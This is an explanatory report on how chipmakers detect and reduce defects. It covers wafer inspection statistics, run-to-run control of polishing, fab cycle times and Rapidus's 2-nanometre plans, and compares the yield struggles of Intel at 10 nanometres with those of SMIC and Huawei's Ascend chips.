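Inspecting two wafers gives a 19% chance of detecting a flaw. Engineers need to inspect 22 wafers for a 90% chance, and at two per lot, the fab will have processed 11 lots, or 275 wafers, by then. If the machine also misses half of the flaws it scans, they need to inspect 45 wafers, and the fab will have processed more than 550.

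A gradual increase in defects is harder to detect than a clear flaw. The roadmap's 2003 target allowed 48 chip-killing faults per square metre at each mask level, an average of 3.4 per wafer. At that average, one wafer may easily have two faults and the next five by chance. Detecting a 50% increase would require scanning about 11 entire wafers, using the thresholds applied earlier to split lots (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real increase). As the defect rate falls, engineers must inspect more wafers to detect the same percentage increase.

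Fabs balance inspection sensitivity against speed differently as a process matures. During development, they can run slow, highly sensitive inspections because they have few wafers and want to learn about every kind of defect. In volume production, they need to scan more wafers faster to limit the damage from an excursion. The ITRS roadmap described high sensitivity and high throughput as normally conflicting, and predicted that future processes would need both.

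### Defects below the surface

Inspection from above works best on flat patterns, and transistors are no longer flat. In a FinFET, the type used in the 16-nanometre wafers at Fab 14B, current flows through an upright fin of silicon, and the gate that controls it wraps over three sides of the fin. In the newer gate-all-around design, current flows through a stack of thin silicon sheets, and gate material fills the narrow gaps between them. Residue in one of those gaps is under at least one sheet, so an ordinary surface image may not show it.

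Deep holes in the wiring cause a similar problem. The ITRS roadmap noted that little light or other energy reaches the bottom of a narrow hole and returns to the detector, and that a single layer may have up to 10 billion such structures. Some faults, such as a missing electrical connection under a surface that looks normal, leave no visible trace.

Engineers have several indirect methods. Under an electron beam, a contact with no connection below it charges differently from its neighbours and appears brighter or darker, so a surface image can reveal a buried break. Scatterometry can measure the average shape of thousands of repeated structures, but one bad structure barely changes the average. To see a particular buried defect directly, engineers usually cut a thin slice from the die and image it with an electron microscope, which destroys the die and takes far too long for routine monitoring.

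As a result, engineers get more of their evidence about a new process from electrical tests, which they can run only after later steps have connected the transistors. Three-dimensional transistors therefore tend to delay the detection of defects as well as make each one harder to find.

### Correcting a machine that drifts

A fab can automatically correct some departures from normal because they are predictable. An early test case was chemical-mechanical polishing, which flattens a wafer between layers. The machine presses the wafer face down on a rotating pad while slurry, a liquid containing fine abrasive particles, flows over the pad. The pad wears, so each successive wafer loses less material in the same time. If too much insulating film remains, holes etched through it later may not reach the metal below. In *Yield improvement at the contact process through run-to-run control*, Khan,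 El Chemali and colleagues treated polishing and etching as the two crucial steps for the yield of contacts made through such holes.

According to *Novel Techniques for the Run by Run Process Control of Chemical-Mechanical Polishing* (Smith, 1996), chipmakers usually handled this by keeping the machine's settings fixed, plotting the results on a chart and stopping production for maintenance when the results strayed too far. A pad typically lasted 100 to 200 wafers under tight limits. Run-to-run control instead adjusts the settings slightly after every run, which may be one wafer or one lot.

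The simplest version has one setting, u, such as the speed of the table, and one result, y, such as the removal rate. Engineers first vary the setting in an experiment and fit a straight line:

y = a + b·u

The slope b describes how strongly the result responds to the setting. The offset a covers everything else, including the state of the pad. The controller keeps b fixed and revises a after each run:

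aₙ = w(yₙ − b·uₙ) + (1 − w)aₙ₋₁

The expression yₙ − b·uₙ is the offset that the latest measurement implies. The new estimate is an average of that figure and the previous estimate, with a weight w between 0 and 1. Older measurements count for less and less, which is why engineers call this an exponentially weighted moving average. The controller then chooses the next setting so that the model's result equals the target T:

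uₙ₊₁ = (T − aₙ)/b

The real machine may respond with a slope β that differs from the model's b. The corrections settle down only if

0 < wβ/b < 2

After a single disturbance, the remaining error is multiplied by 1 − wβ/b on each run. If the model is accurate and w is 0.5, the error halves each run. If the machine responds five times as strongly as the model predicts, the factor is −1.5, so each correction overshoots by more than the last.

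Pad wear is a continuing disturbance. Suppose it lowers the removal rate by 1 unit per run, w is 0.5 and the model's slope is correct. Before each run, the controller cancels half of the latest error, and wear then lowers the rate by another unit. If the process starts on target, the shortfall is 1 unit after the first run, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it levels off at 2, where the correction equals one run's wear. In general, the steady error is the drift per run divided by w.

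Now suppose measurements arrive five runs late because the wafers wait in a queue. The controller matches each measurement with the setting used for that run, so its estimate of the offset is correct for the pad as it was five runs earlier. The pad has lost 5 more units since then, so the steady error rises from 2 units to 7. The delay also reduces how inaccurate the model can be before the errors start to grow. With w at 0.5, the machine's response can be almost four times what the model predicts if measurements are prompt, but only about 2.2 times if they are five runs late.

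A higher weight follows drift more closely but also reacts more to random noise. For an accurate model with prompt measurements, Smith's derivation gives

mean squared error = 2σ²/(2 − w) + δ²/w²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and δ is the drift per run. If the drift is 1 unit and σ is 5, the best weight is about 0.46, with a mean squared error of 37. A weight of 1 raises it to 51, because the controller treats every chance variation as a real change. A weight of 0.1 raises it to 126, because the corrections lag far behind the wear. Smith also examined a controller that uses a second moving average to estimate the drift itself. It removes the steady error but overshoots more and is more sensitive to noise.

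### The polishing experiments

Smith tested these methods on two machines, using four adjustable settings to control the removal rate and its unevenness across the wafer. For each machine, the researchers first fit the model to data from a designed experiment. They then chose weights of 0.5 for the removal rate and 0.3 for unevenness, slightly higher than simulations had suggested, to follow the drift more closely.

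The first machine was an older one with a lot of noise. The mean squared error in its removal rate was 32,000 in a run with fixed settings and 3,600 in a run with the controller, which corresponds to typical errors of about 18 and 6 nanometres per minute. Because this compares one run with another, some of the difference could come from the pads or the condition of the machine, but a ninefold reduction is unlikely to be only luck.

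In a longer second experiment, described in *Compensating for CMP Pad Wear Using Run by Run Feedback Control*, Smith, Boning and colleagues (1996) polished 500 wafers on a single pad, in lots of ten. They measured the film at nine points on the last two wafers of each lot, before and after polishing, and used the results to set the machine for the next lot. The average removal rate was 159.7 nanometres per minute against a target of 160. It varied by 2.0% from wafer to wafer, and the amount removed varied by 3.3% within a wafer. Neither figure had worsened by the end of the run.

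The pad lasted for at least 500 wafers, two and a half times the usual maximum of 200. The researchers used their model to estimate the results without control, rather than polishing another 500 wafers with fixed settings, so the usual pad life is a better comparison. One of the researchers worked for the company that made the machine. The researchers also suggested that a pad might last 1,000 wafers or more, but they did not test this.

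The wafers also had a plain oxide film with no circuits on it, whereas production wafers polish unevenly because dense and sparse patterns wear at different rates. The experiment showed that feedback could hold a machine on target, but it measured film removal rather than chip yield, so it did not show how many additional chips a fab would gain.

Even so, steadier machines should help engineers learn, because variation in film thickness adds to the noise that hides small improvements in split-lot experiments.

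### Faster measurements and virtual metrology

Delays like the five-run one in the example are why researchers soon tried to measure wafers closer to the polishing machine. In *NOVA In-Line CMP Metrology and Its Use for Lot-to-Lot Process Control* (1998), Smith, Fang and colleagues gave the controller measurements from an in-line thickness gauge. *Advanced Process Control in Dielectric Chemical Mechanical Polishing (CMP)* (Fang, Smith and colleagues, 1999) argued that fabs also needed better in-line measurements of the wafer's surface shape, since thickness alone does not show how flat the surface is.

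Virtual metrology is meant to avoid the wait. Engineers fit a statistical model to the machine's sensor readings, such as pressure, temperature and motor current, for wafers that they have also measured. They then use the model to predict the results for wafers they have not measured. A fab can estimate the result for every wafer as soon as the machine finishes, and adjust the settings without waiting for the queue.

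In the drift example, accurate predictions would bring the steady error back from 7 units to 2. But if the predictions are consistently 3 units too high, the controller will shift the true result 3 units lower, and the predicted values will not reveal the mistake. Fabs still need real measurements to check the model, especially after maintenance or a change of materials, when the relation between sensor readings and results may no longer hold.

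### Faults that a controller cannot correct

Run-to-run control works when engineers know what to measure, which setting affects it and roughly how strongly. In the photoresist incident, they knew none of these things. The coating machines could have spread the contaminated photoresist at the right speed and thickness while the foreign polymer spoiled the pattern. Virtual metrology based on the machines' sensors would probably have predicted normal wafers. Someone had to notice the low yield, trace it to one batch of one chemical and stop using that batch.

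A controller can even hide a new fault. Suppose a bad batch of slurry removes material more slowly and scratches the wafer. The controller raises the table speed and the film thickness returns to target, but the scratches continue to kill dies. Engineers can guard against this by monitoring the settings and the estimated offset as well as the results. A worn pad changes the offset gradually, so a sudden jump suggests a different cause. Engineers still have to find that cause, and AI-assisted diagnosis is meant to speed up the search.

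TSMC's *2024 Annual Report*, published in 2025, describes using machine learning to detect and classify faults and to control equipment and processes. The stated aims include keeping machines of the same type consistent and identifying potential defects from process variations. This is TSMC's own account of its systems, and it doesn't measure how much sooner the company now catches faults. Incoming chemicals remain a concern, and TSMC's *2024 Sustainability Report* lists stronger quality control for mixed acids to address particle contamination.

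## Rapidus and the attempt to shorten factory cycle time

Inspection reveals some faults within days, but engineers usually have to wait for finished wafers to learn whether a change has raised yield. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, has built its plans around shortening that wait. It aims to get a wafer through a 2-nanometre process in 50 days, compared with about 120 at other fabs.

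### Why a wafer spends months in a fab

Machines work on a wafer for only a small part of its time in the fab. In *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing*, Rahman, McCreadie and colleagues (2026) analysed records of 22 lots from a fab run by the hard disk maker Seagate. The median route had 646 steps, and a lot took 23.4 days on average. Processing took 20% of that time, queues took 29%, and everything else, including transport, loading, holds and rework, took 51%. The shares may differ in a 2-nanometre fab, which is much more complex than this 200 mm wafer line, but the same kinds of delay occur there.

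One cause is that wafers keep returning to the same machines. The Seagate lots went through only 57 kinds of operation, so a wafer on a 646-step route goes through each about eleven times on average. In a logic fab, wafers return to the lithography machines for every patterned layer. If one of those machines breaks down, it delays wafers at many different stages, and after the repair they reach the next machine close together.

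The worst bottleneck on the Seagate line also moved over time, from the deposition of insulating films to inspection. Rahman and colleagues estimated that halving the wait at the worst step would cut the average cycle time by only 7%.

Some machines also process wafers in batches. Most fabs anneal wafers (heat them to repair damage) and grow protective oxide layers in batches of two dozen or more, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Suppose a furnace holds 100 wafers and runs for 5 hours, and a lot of 25 arrives every 90 minutes. The first lot waits 4.5 hours for the fourth, and the average lot waits 2.25 hours, so the step takes 7.25 hours on average even if the furnace is free. All four lots then arrive at the next machine together, and three have to queue.

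Processing wafers in lots also causes delay at machines that take one wafer at a time. If a machine needs 2 minutes per wafer, a lot of 25 occupies it for 50 minutes, and each wafer spends 48 of those minutes waiting for the other 24. Over 400 such steps, the waiting adds up to about 13 days.

### How queues grow when machines are busy

The standard estimate of the wait at a machine is Kingman's approximation:

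W ≈ [(cₐ² + cₛ²)/2] × [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × t

W is the average wait, t is the average processing time and ρ is the machine's utilisation, the share of time it is busy. cₐ and cₛ measure how irregular the times between arrivals and the processing times are, and each is the standard deviation of those times divided by their average.

The middle term, ρ/(1 − ρ), rises from 5.7 at 85% utilisation to 19 at 95%, which makes the wait about 3.4 times as long, other things equal. If every queue on the Seagate line grew by that factor and nothing else changed, the average cycle time would rise from 23 days to 39.

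A fab can shorten its queues by lowering utilisation. Going from 95% to 85% would cut queues by 70% and output by about a tenth. Managers are reluctant to leave machines idle because a single EUV machine costs well over $100 million. They can also shorten queues by making the work more regular, with fewer breakdowns and smaller batches. Halving both cₐ and cₛ would cut the wait by three-quarters without reducing output.

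Kingman's approximation treats each machine separately and assumes that arrivals are independent. As Rahman and colleagues point out, repeated visits to the same machine and batch processing violate that assumption, so the formula is better for showing why busy fabs are slow than for predicting a particular fab's cycle time.

### Getting some wafers through sooner

A fab that cannot speed up every lot can still speed up the ones its engineers need most, called hot lots, by moving them to the front of every queue. In the standard model of a queue with priorities, ordinary lots wait about 5% longer if hot lots use 5% of a machine's capacity, and 33% longer if hot lots use 25%.

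Smaller lots reduce the time wafers spend waiting for one another. On the machine that needs 2 minutes per wafer, a lot of five finishes in 10 minutes instead of 50, which saves 11 days over 400 steps. But the fab then has to move five times as many containers for the same output, and any machine that needs a fixed set-up time for each lot loses capacity.

Engineers can also use short-loop wafers, which go through only part of the process. To study breaks in the wiring, for example, they can print long test wires on a blank wafer, without any transistors, and check whether current gets through. This may take a week or two. They can also stop some wafers just before the step they want to study and store them for the next experiment.

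Short loops miss faults that depend on the omitted steps. For example, wiring tested in a short loop on a blank wafer has a flat surface beneath it, instead of the transistors it must lie over and connect to on a real chip. So a correction that works in a short loop still needs a test on complete wafers.

### One wafer at a time

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus, and government support had reached about ¥2.4 trillion by April 2026, according to TrendForce (2026). The company's fab is in Chitose, Hokkaido. Rapidus plans to handle wafers one at a time at every step of wafer processing, including annealing and oxidation. Other fabs already do this at many steps, but not all.

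Single-wafer processing lets engineers change a setting for one wafer, inspect the result and, if it is good, use the new setting for the following wafers. Rapidus described this method in an announcement carried by Design & Reuse, and said the extra data would help train AI models to improve yield.

Single-wafer machines save the most time when engineers have several settings to adjust. Four settings with three possible values each give 81 combinations. A furnace applies one combination per run, so testing them all at 5 hours per run takes about 17 days. A machine that processes one wafer in 6 minutes needs about 8 hours. Engineers rarely test every combination, but Ishimaru, Rapidus's chief technology officer, makes the same comparison in slides that show the advantage of single-wafer machines growing with the number of settings.

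Rapidus presented its cycle times at the Hot Chips conference in 2025. Van Gerven (2025), in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, reported 50 days for normal production, against a typical 120, and 15 days for hot lots. The Rapidus figures are targets, and the 120-day figure is also uncertain, since a workshop abstract by Ishimaru put the time needed to make an advanced wafer at nearly six months.

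If the process has about 1,000 steps, a 15-day hot lot can spend an average of only about 22 minutes on each, including transport. Processing a full lot of 25 wafers would often take longer than that, even without transport, so the fastest hot lots would presumably contain only a few wafers.

Replacing the batch furnaces probably accounts for a small part of the promised saving. In the earlier example, a lot needs 7.25 hours at the furnace and would need 2.5 hours on a single-wafer machine. Making that change at forty such steps would save 8 days out of 70. The rest would have to come mainly from shorter queues and smaller lots, which any fab could achieve by accepting lower output or buying more machines.

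A fab also needs more single-wafer machines than furnaces to process the same number of wafers. The furnace in the example can process 20 wafers an hour and the single-wafer machine 10, so the fab needs two single-wafer machines to match one furnace. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* lists lower output per machine, higher cost and possibly longer cycle times among the drawbacks. By Kingman's approximation, cycle times would get longer if Rapidus bought too few machines and ran them close to full capacity.

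### From first transistors to the 2027 target

According to Converge Digest, Rapidus received its first EUV machine in December 2024, exposed its first wafer in April 2025 and had working 2-nanometre transistors by 10 July, 12 days after the first lot entered the line. A fab makes the transistors first, so those 12 days probably covered only the early part of the process. The line was also nearly empty, so queues would have been short. Rapidus plans to process 25,000 wafers a month, and its cycle time at that volume could be very different.

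Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025) noted that Rapidus president Atsuyoshi Koike did not disclose how many chips on the prototype wafers worked. A few months earlier, according to DIGITIMES, he had called the work a "first round" of development and warned against overestimating the chances of mass production in 2027.

Rapidus nevertheless aimed to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, from October 2027 to March 2028. Wang reported in *Rapidus aims for 2nm ramp in FY2027 with fourfold capacity boost* that the company plans to quadruple output within a year of the start. Rapidus also hopes to reach a commercial yield in 3 to 6 months, compared with about a year at other advanced fabs, according to Futurum's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*.

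### Trouble with memory cells

In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Rapidus had not yet made working cells of SRAM, the fast memory built into processors. *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, cites people familiar with the matter who said that Rapidus had needed stable SRAM production by the summer to meet its schedule and was at least several months late. They also described persistent trouble with dust and particles in the clean room. They thought Rapidus might still succeed with the process, but possibly after years of delay.

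A company can have working transistors and still be unable to make SRAM. A standard SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four hold the bit, and the other two connect the cell to the wires that read and write it. The connecting transistors must be strong enough to change the bit during writing but too weak to disturb it during reading. Small differences between neighbouring transistors can upset this balance, even if each one switches properly.

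An accelerator also needs a huge number of these cells. The H100 has 400 million in its 50 megabytes of shared cache alone. If one cell in a million fails, the cache on each chip will have about 400 bad ones. Spare rows and columns can replace some of them, but the memory is usable only if the failure rate is extremely low.

SRAM is also one of the best tools for finding defects. Every cell has an address, so an electrical test shows exactly where the failures are, and engineers know where to cut the chip open. The pattern of failures also helps, since a failed row suggests a different cause from a single failed cell. These results are much less useful if nearly every cell fails.

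Rapidus replied that it was still aiming to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026), it declined to discuss its research but pointed to a September report in which a government-commissioned panel of outside experts found that development was progressing.

On 3 December, Rapidus postponed production of some of its most advanced chips, including those for AI data centres, to the year ending March 2029 or later. A spokesperson attributed the delay to customers' rising technical demands as AI advances, according to a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网科技's *日本"全村希望" Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026). Other chips are still due to enter production by March 2028. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) describes these as mainly standard products for uses such as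 cars and robots, probably in limited volumes.

Customer demands may be only part of the explanation. According to 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本"芯片国家队"推迟出货* (2026), the Japanese newspaper Nikkei also reported problems with stable production and slow improvement in the memory cells, and expected yield to take time to rise after the launch. Slow improvement could mean that some cells now work, but the report is unclear on this.

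### What a shorter cycle is worth

Suppose testing, diagnosis and correction take four weeks at any fab. A fab with 50 days of processing then has a 78-day learning cycle and can complete 4.7 cycles a year. A fab with 120 days of processing has a 148-day cycle and can complete 2.5. Rapidus would therefore get almost twice as many cycles by processing wafers 2.4 times as fast.

This could make up for a fair amount of inexperience. If engineers at the slower fab remove half of the remaining defects in each cycle, Rapidus's engineers can keep up by removing at least 31% in each of their shorter cycles.

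About 16 months passed between Rapidus's first working transistors and the November report. That is enough time for six consecutive learning cycles of 78 days, or more if they overlapped. Engineers can also test memory cells before the upper wiring is finished. So either the pilot line was slower than planned, or the engineers could not find or fix the main causes of failure with the results they had. The report does not show which, and it contains no evidence that single-wafer processing itself was at fault.

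Shorter waits between steps also give wafers less time to oxidise or collect contamination. With a shorter cycle, a fault that escapes inspection damages fewer wafers. For example, a fault might occur a third of the way through the process and be discovered only at the end. In a fab that processes 25,000 wafers a month, that would put about 28,000 wafers at risk with a 50-day process and 67,000 with a 120-day one.

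A shorter cycle time does not reduce the number of wafers a split-lot experiment needs to detect a small yield gain, and a pilot line has few to spare. Measuring every wafer between steps helps only if engineers measure something that affects yield.

Rapidus also had little production experience to draw on. Its process derives from one that IBM announced in 2021, and more than 150 Rapidus engineers went to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, to learn it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. IBM no longer runs high-volume chip factories, so Rapidus's engineers must find many of the faults that appear only in volume production themselves.

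## Intel's 10-nanometre process and SMIC's 7-nanometre process

Rapidus has EUV machines, which can print a chip's finest layers in one exposure. Intel in the 2010s and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in the 2020s tried to make similarly fine patterns without EUV, by patterning each of these layers in several steps. Intel did not think EUV was ready for production, and SMIC cannot buy EUV machines because of export controls. Both companies had low yields for years, and Intel's volume production, planned for 2016, did not start until 2019.

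### How multiple patterning works

Fabs without EUV use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. The wavelength limits the pitch, which is the distance from the edge of one printed line to the same edge of the next. The smallest pitch a machine can print in one exposure is

p = λ/(2·NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide an angle of light the lens gathers. The best DUV machines have an NA of 1.35, so their limit is about 71 nanometres, and fabs usually stay near 80 to leave a margin. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's newest process and measured a smallest wiring pitch of 32.5 nanometres.

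A fab can get past the limit by splitting a pattern between two masks. It prints every second line and etches it into a hard film, then coats the wafer with fresh resist and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. The second set of lines has to fall exactly midway between the first. If the lines and gaps are each 20 nanometres wide, a shift of 5 nanometres leaves a gap of 15 nanometres on one side and 25 on the other, and two wires may touch across the narrower gap.

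The other method, self-aligned double patterning, avoids that second exposure:

1. Print a row of temporary lines, for example at a pitch of 80 nanometres.
2. Coat them evenly with a thin film that covers their tops and sides.
3. Etch straight down until the film remains only on the sides.
4. Remove the temporary lines, which leaves two thin walls in place of each one.
5. Etch the layer below, using the walls as the mask.

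The new pitch is 40 nanometres. If engineers use the walls as temporary lines and repeat steps 2 to 4, they get four lines for each one printed, which is called quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner concluded that SMIC prints the lines for its transistor fins at a pitch of 128 nanometres and ends up with fins at a pitch of 32 nanometres.

The spacing now depends on the width of the temporary lines and the thickness of the film. If a temporary line is 2 nanometres too wide, the gap between its two walls is also 2 nanometres too wide, and the gaps outside the walls are too narrow. Quadruple patterning adds errors from a second round. In SMIC's finest wiring layer, the wires alternated between about 21.5 and 24 nanometres in width.

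The walls also form closed loops around the ends of the temporary lines, so the fab needs more masks to cut them into separate wires. A misplaced cut can leave two wires joined or damage a neighbouring wire. At the finest pitches the cuts may need several exposures, which is one reason a single layer can require five or six rounds.

### Why extra rounds slow learning

Alignment errors accumulate when each exposure is aligned to the one before it. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1.5 nanometres, the fourth exposure's position relative to the starting layer has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √4, or 3 nanometres.

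Every round of patterning also exposes the wafer to more particles. Suppose a chip has ten very fine layers and each round adds 0.005 fatal defects per cm². With one round per layer, these layers contribute 0.05 defects per cm², and an 8 cm² die without spare circuits has a yield of 67%. With four rounds per layer, they contribute 0.2 defects per cm², and the yield falls to 20%. EUV has printing errors of its own, so the real difference may be smaller.

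At the ITRS roadmap's 1.5 days per mask level, 30 additional exposures would also lengthen a 90-day process to 135 days. If each learning cycle included another four weeks for testing, diagnosis and correction, engineers would complete 2.2 consecutive cycles a year instead of 3.1.

They also have more systematic defects to find. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Systematic Yield Issues Now Top Priority At Advanced Nodes*, Andrzej Strojwas, chief technology officer of the yield software company PDF Solutions, recalled that fabs used to eliminate most of these before volume production began. Now they persist into early production. GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, found one in its 14-nanometre process, where two electrical contacts printed with separate masks sometimes touched. The fault occurred in one standard circuit block with unusually little space between the contacts and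 caused a die loss of more than 5% at the wafer's edge. Engineers found the fault by matching electrical failures to the chip's layout, then corrected the mask pattern to widen the gap.

### Intel's three delays

Intel began making 14-nanometre chips in 2014 and planned to ship 10-nanometre ones in the second half of 2016. In July 2015 it delayed them to the second half of 2017. CRN's *Moore's Law Delay* quotes Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, as saying lithography was getting more difficult with each generation. According to CDRinfo, the industry expected 10-nanometre chips to need triple patterning on three to five wiring layers, while earlier generations had needed only double patterning.

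Intel missed the 2017 date too. In January 2018 it confirmed that it was shipping 10-nanometre processors in small volumes. *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018) identified them as modest dual-core laptop chips whose buyer Intel would not name, and SemiAccurate's *When is Intel's 10nm process scheduled for* (2018) dismissed the shipments as a PR stunt. Intel had by then scheduled volume production for the second half of 2018, but in April it postponed it to 2019.

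In Intel's *Earnings Call Transcript 2018* (2018), Krzanich said that yields were improving, but more slowly than expected. He said Intel had traced the problem to the effect of multiple patterning on defects, with some features needing "four, five, six layers of patterning". It had identified the fixes but needed time to introduce and qualify them.

Intel's target was also unusually ambitious. An Intel executive quoted by MacSurfer said that the company had aimed to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area without EUV, and had to use quadruple patterning to do it. A normal generation roughly doubles density, which means shrinking lengths by about 29%, whereas a factor of 2.7 means shrinking them by 39%. Intel's chief financial officer admitted in 2018 that the company "bit off a little too much in this case" (HEXUS, 2018).

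Intel also made other changes in this process. It switched its two lowest wiring layers from copper to cobalt, which withstands high currents better in very thin wires but was new to volume production. It also placed the contact for each transistor's gate directly above the working part of the transistor instead of off to one side, which saves space but leaves less room for error. Intel has not published its yield losses by cause, so nobody outside the company can tell how much these changes contributed to the losses.

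### Slow learning or an overambitious process

Learning can only rescue a process if engineers can remove the main causes of failure without redesigning it. A simple model is

Dₙ = D_min + (D₀ − D_min)·rⁿ

where Dₙ is the defect density after n learning cycles, D₀ here is the density at the start, r is the share of removable defects that survives each cycle, and D_min is the density that the recipe causes however well engineers run it. Suppose production starts at 2 defects per cm² and engineers remove half of the removable ones each cycle. After five cycles, a 1 cm² chip yields 94% if D_min is zero but only 58% if D_min is 0.5. Further cycles would add almost nothing until somebody changed the recipe.

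The two and a half years or so between Intel's original date and the middle of 2019 were long enough for five consecutive cycles of 163 days, the length in the example with 30 extra exposures. Even if engineers had removed only 30% of the defects in each cycle, they would have cut defects by a factor of six, in addition to any improvement from what they learned before 2016. Slow cycles alone therefore do not easily explain the delay. Either the process started with extremely many defects, or many of its defects needed a redesign.

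TSMC's first 7-nanometre process entered volume production in 2018 at a density close to Intel's, also without EUV, so multiple patterning was workable at roughly this scale. But TSMC had reached that density in two smaller steps, with a 10-nanometre process in between, and had kept its finest wiring at a pitch of about 40 nanometres, which double patterning can produce by halving an 80-nanometre pitch. Intel's 36-nanometre pitch was only about 4 nanometres finer, but it was just too fine for double patterning, so Intel needed quadruple patterning.

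The density target therefore probably caused more of the delay than slow learning did, although the two are linked because the target also lengthened the learning cycle. A revised version of the 10-nanometre process worked well enough for Intel to ship laptop processors in volume in 2019 and mainstream server processors, which have much larger dies, in 2021.

Part of the delay was a commercial choice. Intel said in the 2018 call that it had raised the performance of its 14-nanometre products by more than 70% since their launch, so it could keep selling those while yields improved. It had just had its best first quarter ever. In 2019, 10-nanometre chips became worth making in quantity for a company with a good alternative. A company without one might have started sooner.

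### The reported yields of Huawei's Ascend chips

SMIC's 7-nanometre process came to market in 2021, three years after TSMC's, according to Tom's Hardware. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* repeats earlier reports that SMIC copied TSMC's first 7-nanometre generation. If so, SMIC started with an advantage over Intel, since it knew the process could work without EUV. The second version, N+2, appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023, and SMIC also uses it to make Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators. The Ascend 910B has one large logic die, and the 910C joins two of them in a package.

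SMIC and Huawei do not publish yields for these chips. The best-known figures come from a February 2025 Financial Times report, summarised by TrendForce. According to the report, the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had risen to close to 40%, from 20% about a year earlier, making the production line profitable for the first time. Huawei was aiming for 60%, in line with similar chips elsewhere. It is unclear whether the figures count working dies or working finished packages.

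A Korean report in 2024 had also implied a yield of about 20%, for the 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* pointed out that the Korean wording could mean that four in five processors were unusable, or only that four in five had some defect. In the second case, Huawei could sell many of them with a few cores switched off.

A third figure covers only packaging. Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in 2025 that about 75% of 910Cs survived that stage, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. If the 40% figure refers to dies, only about 30% of the dies SMIC made would have ended up in working 910Cs. If it already includes packaging losses, the die yield would have been about 53%.

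No reliable yield measurement from 2026 is public, so it is unknown whether Huawei reached its 60% target. EnkiAI's *SMIC's AI Chip Strategy 2026* still gives 20 to 40% for the 910C, but that figure seems to repeat the older reports.

Taken at face value, the rise from 20% to 40% is a moderate rate of learning. Under the Poisson formula, it means that defect density fell by 43%, whatever the die size. The earlier examples assumed that one good learning cycle would halve defect density, whereas this slightly smaller reduction took a year. Going from 40% to 60% would require almost the same proportional reduction again.

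But SMIC may not have made all of the dies behind these numbers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and that these sustained its production through 2024 and 2025. A teardown cited by the research group Epoch AI found TSMC dies in a 910C. If the Financial Times figures include such chips, part of the improvement could reflect TSMC's yields. Looser standards could also account for some of it, because a company can raise its reported yield by selling chips with more cores switched off.

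### Smaller dies on a newer process

Huawei's 2026 accelerator, the Ascend 950, uses two logic dies of about 400 mm² instead of the 910C's two dies of about 665 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, since the new chip depends much more on SMIC. For a rough illustration, Epoch AI assumed that a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor yields 70%, which implies a defect density of 0.26 per cm². The same density gives these yields for the accelerator dies, with no spare parts:

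| Die | Area | Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² | Yield at half that density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 1.37 cm² | 70% | 84% |
| Ascend 950 | 4.0 cm² | 35% | 59% |
| Ascend 910C | 6.65 cm² | 18% | 42% |

Shrinking the die doubles the share of each wafer's silicon that works, about as much as halving the defect density does for the larger die. Huawei gets this gain without waiting for yield learning, but each package then holds 40% less logic.

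The true yield of the Ascend 950 could be lower than the table suggests, because SMIC makes it with a newer process, N+3. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3 packs 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process that uses some EUV. To reach that density, SMIC had to use quadruple patterning on its finest wiring layer, where N6 needs only double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner published no yield for N+3. In late 2025, TrendForce still described N+2 as the most stable and highest-yielding advanced process in China.

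### What export controls change

The lack of EUV has the clearest effect, since it means SMIC needs extra rounds of patterning, which lengthen its learning cycles. Controls on other equipment could also slow learning, though less visibly. Since October 2022, US rules have required a licence to supply or service equipment for Chinese fabs that make advanced logic chips.

A fab with poorer inspection tools finds faults later, and poor servicing makes its machines less consistent, which adds noise to split-lot experiments. Without the toolmaker's engineers, the fab also has to work out for itself why a machine is drifting, even though the toolmaker may have seen the same fault at other customers.

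It is hard to say how much this has slowed SMIC, because the controls have had large gaps. Patel and colleagues wrote that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new US rules about six months late, or never, which gave Chinese companies time to order years' worth of equipment. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, could still sell some SMIC sites a DUV model capable of 7-nanometre work. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024.

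Intel could buy any inspection tool on the market and call in any supplier's engineers, yet it still took years to fix its yields. SMIC's low yield therefore does not prove that export controls on inspection tools and servicing are working. Patel and colleagues attributed the low yield to an immature process, export controls and the inherent difficulty of making large dies. They did not estimate how much each contributed, and the published yields are not enough to work it out.

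### Selling at low yield

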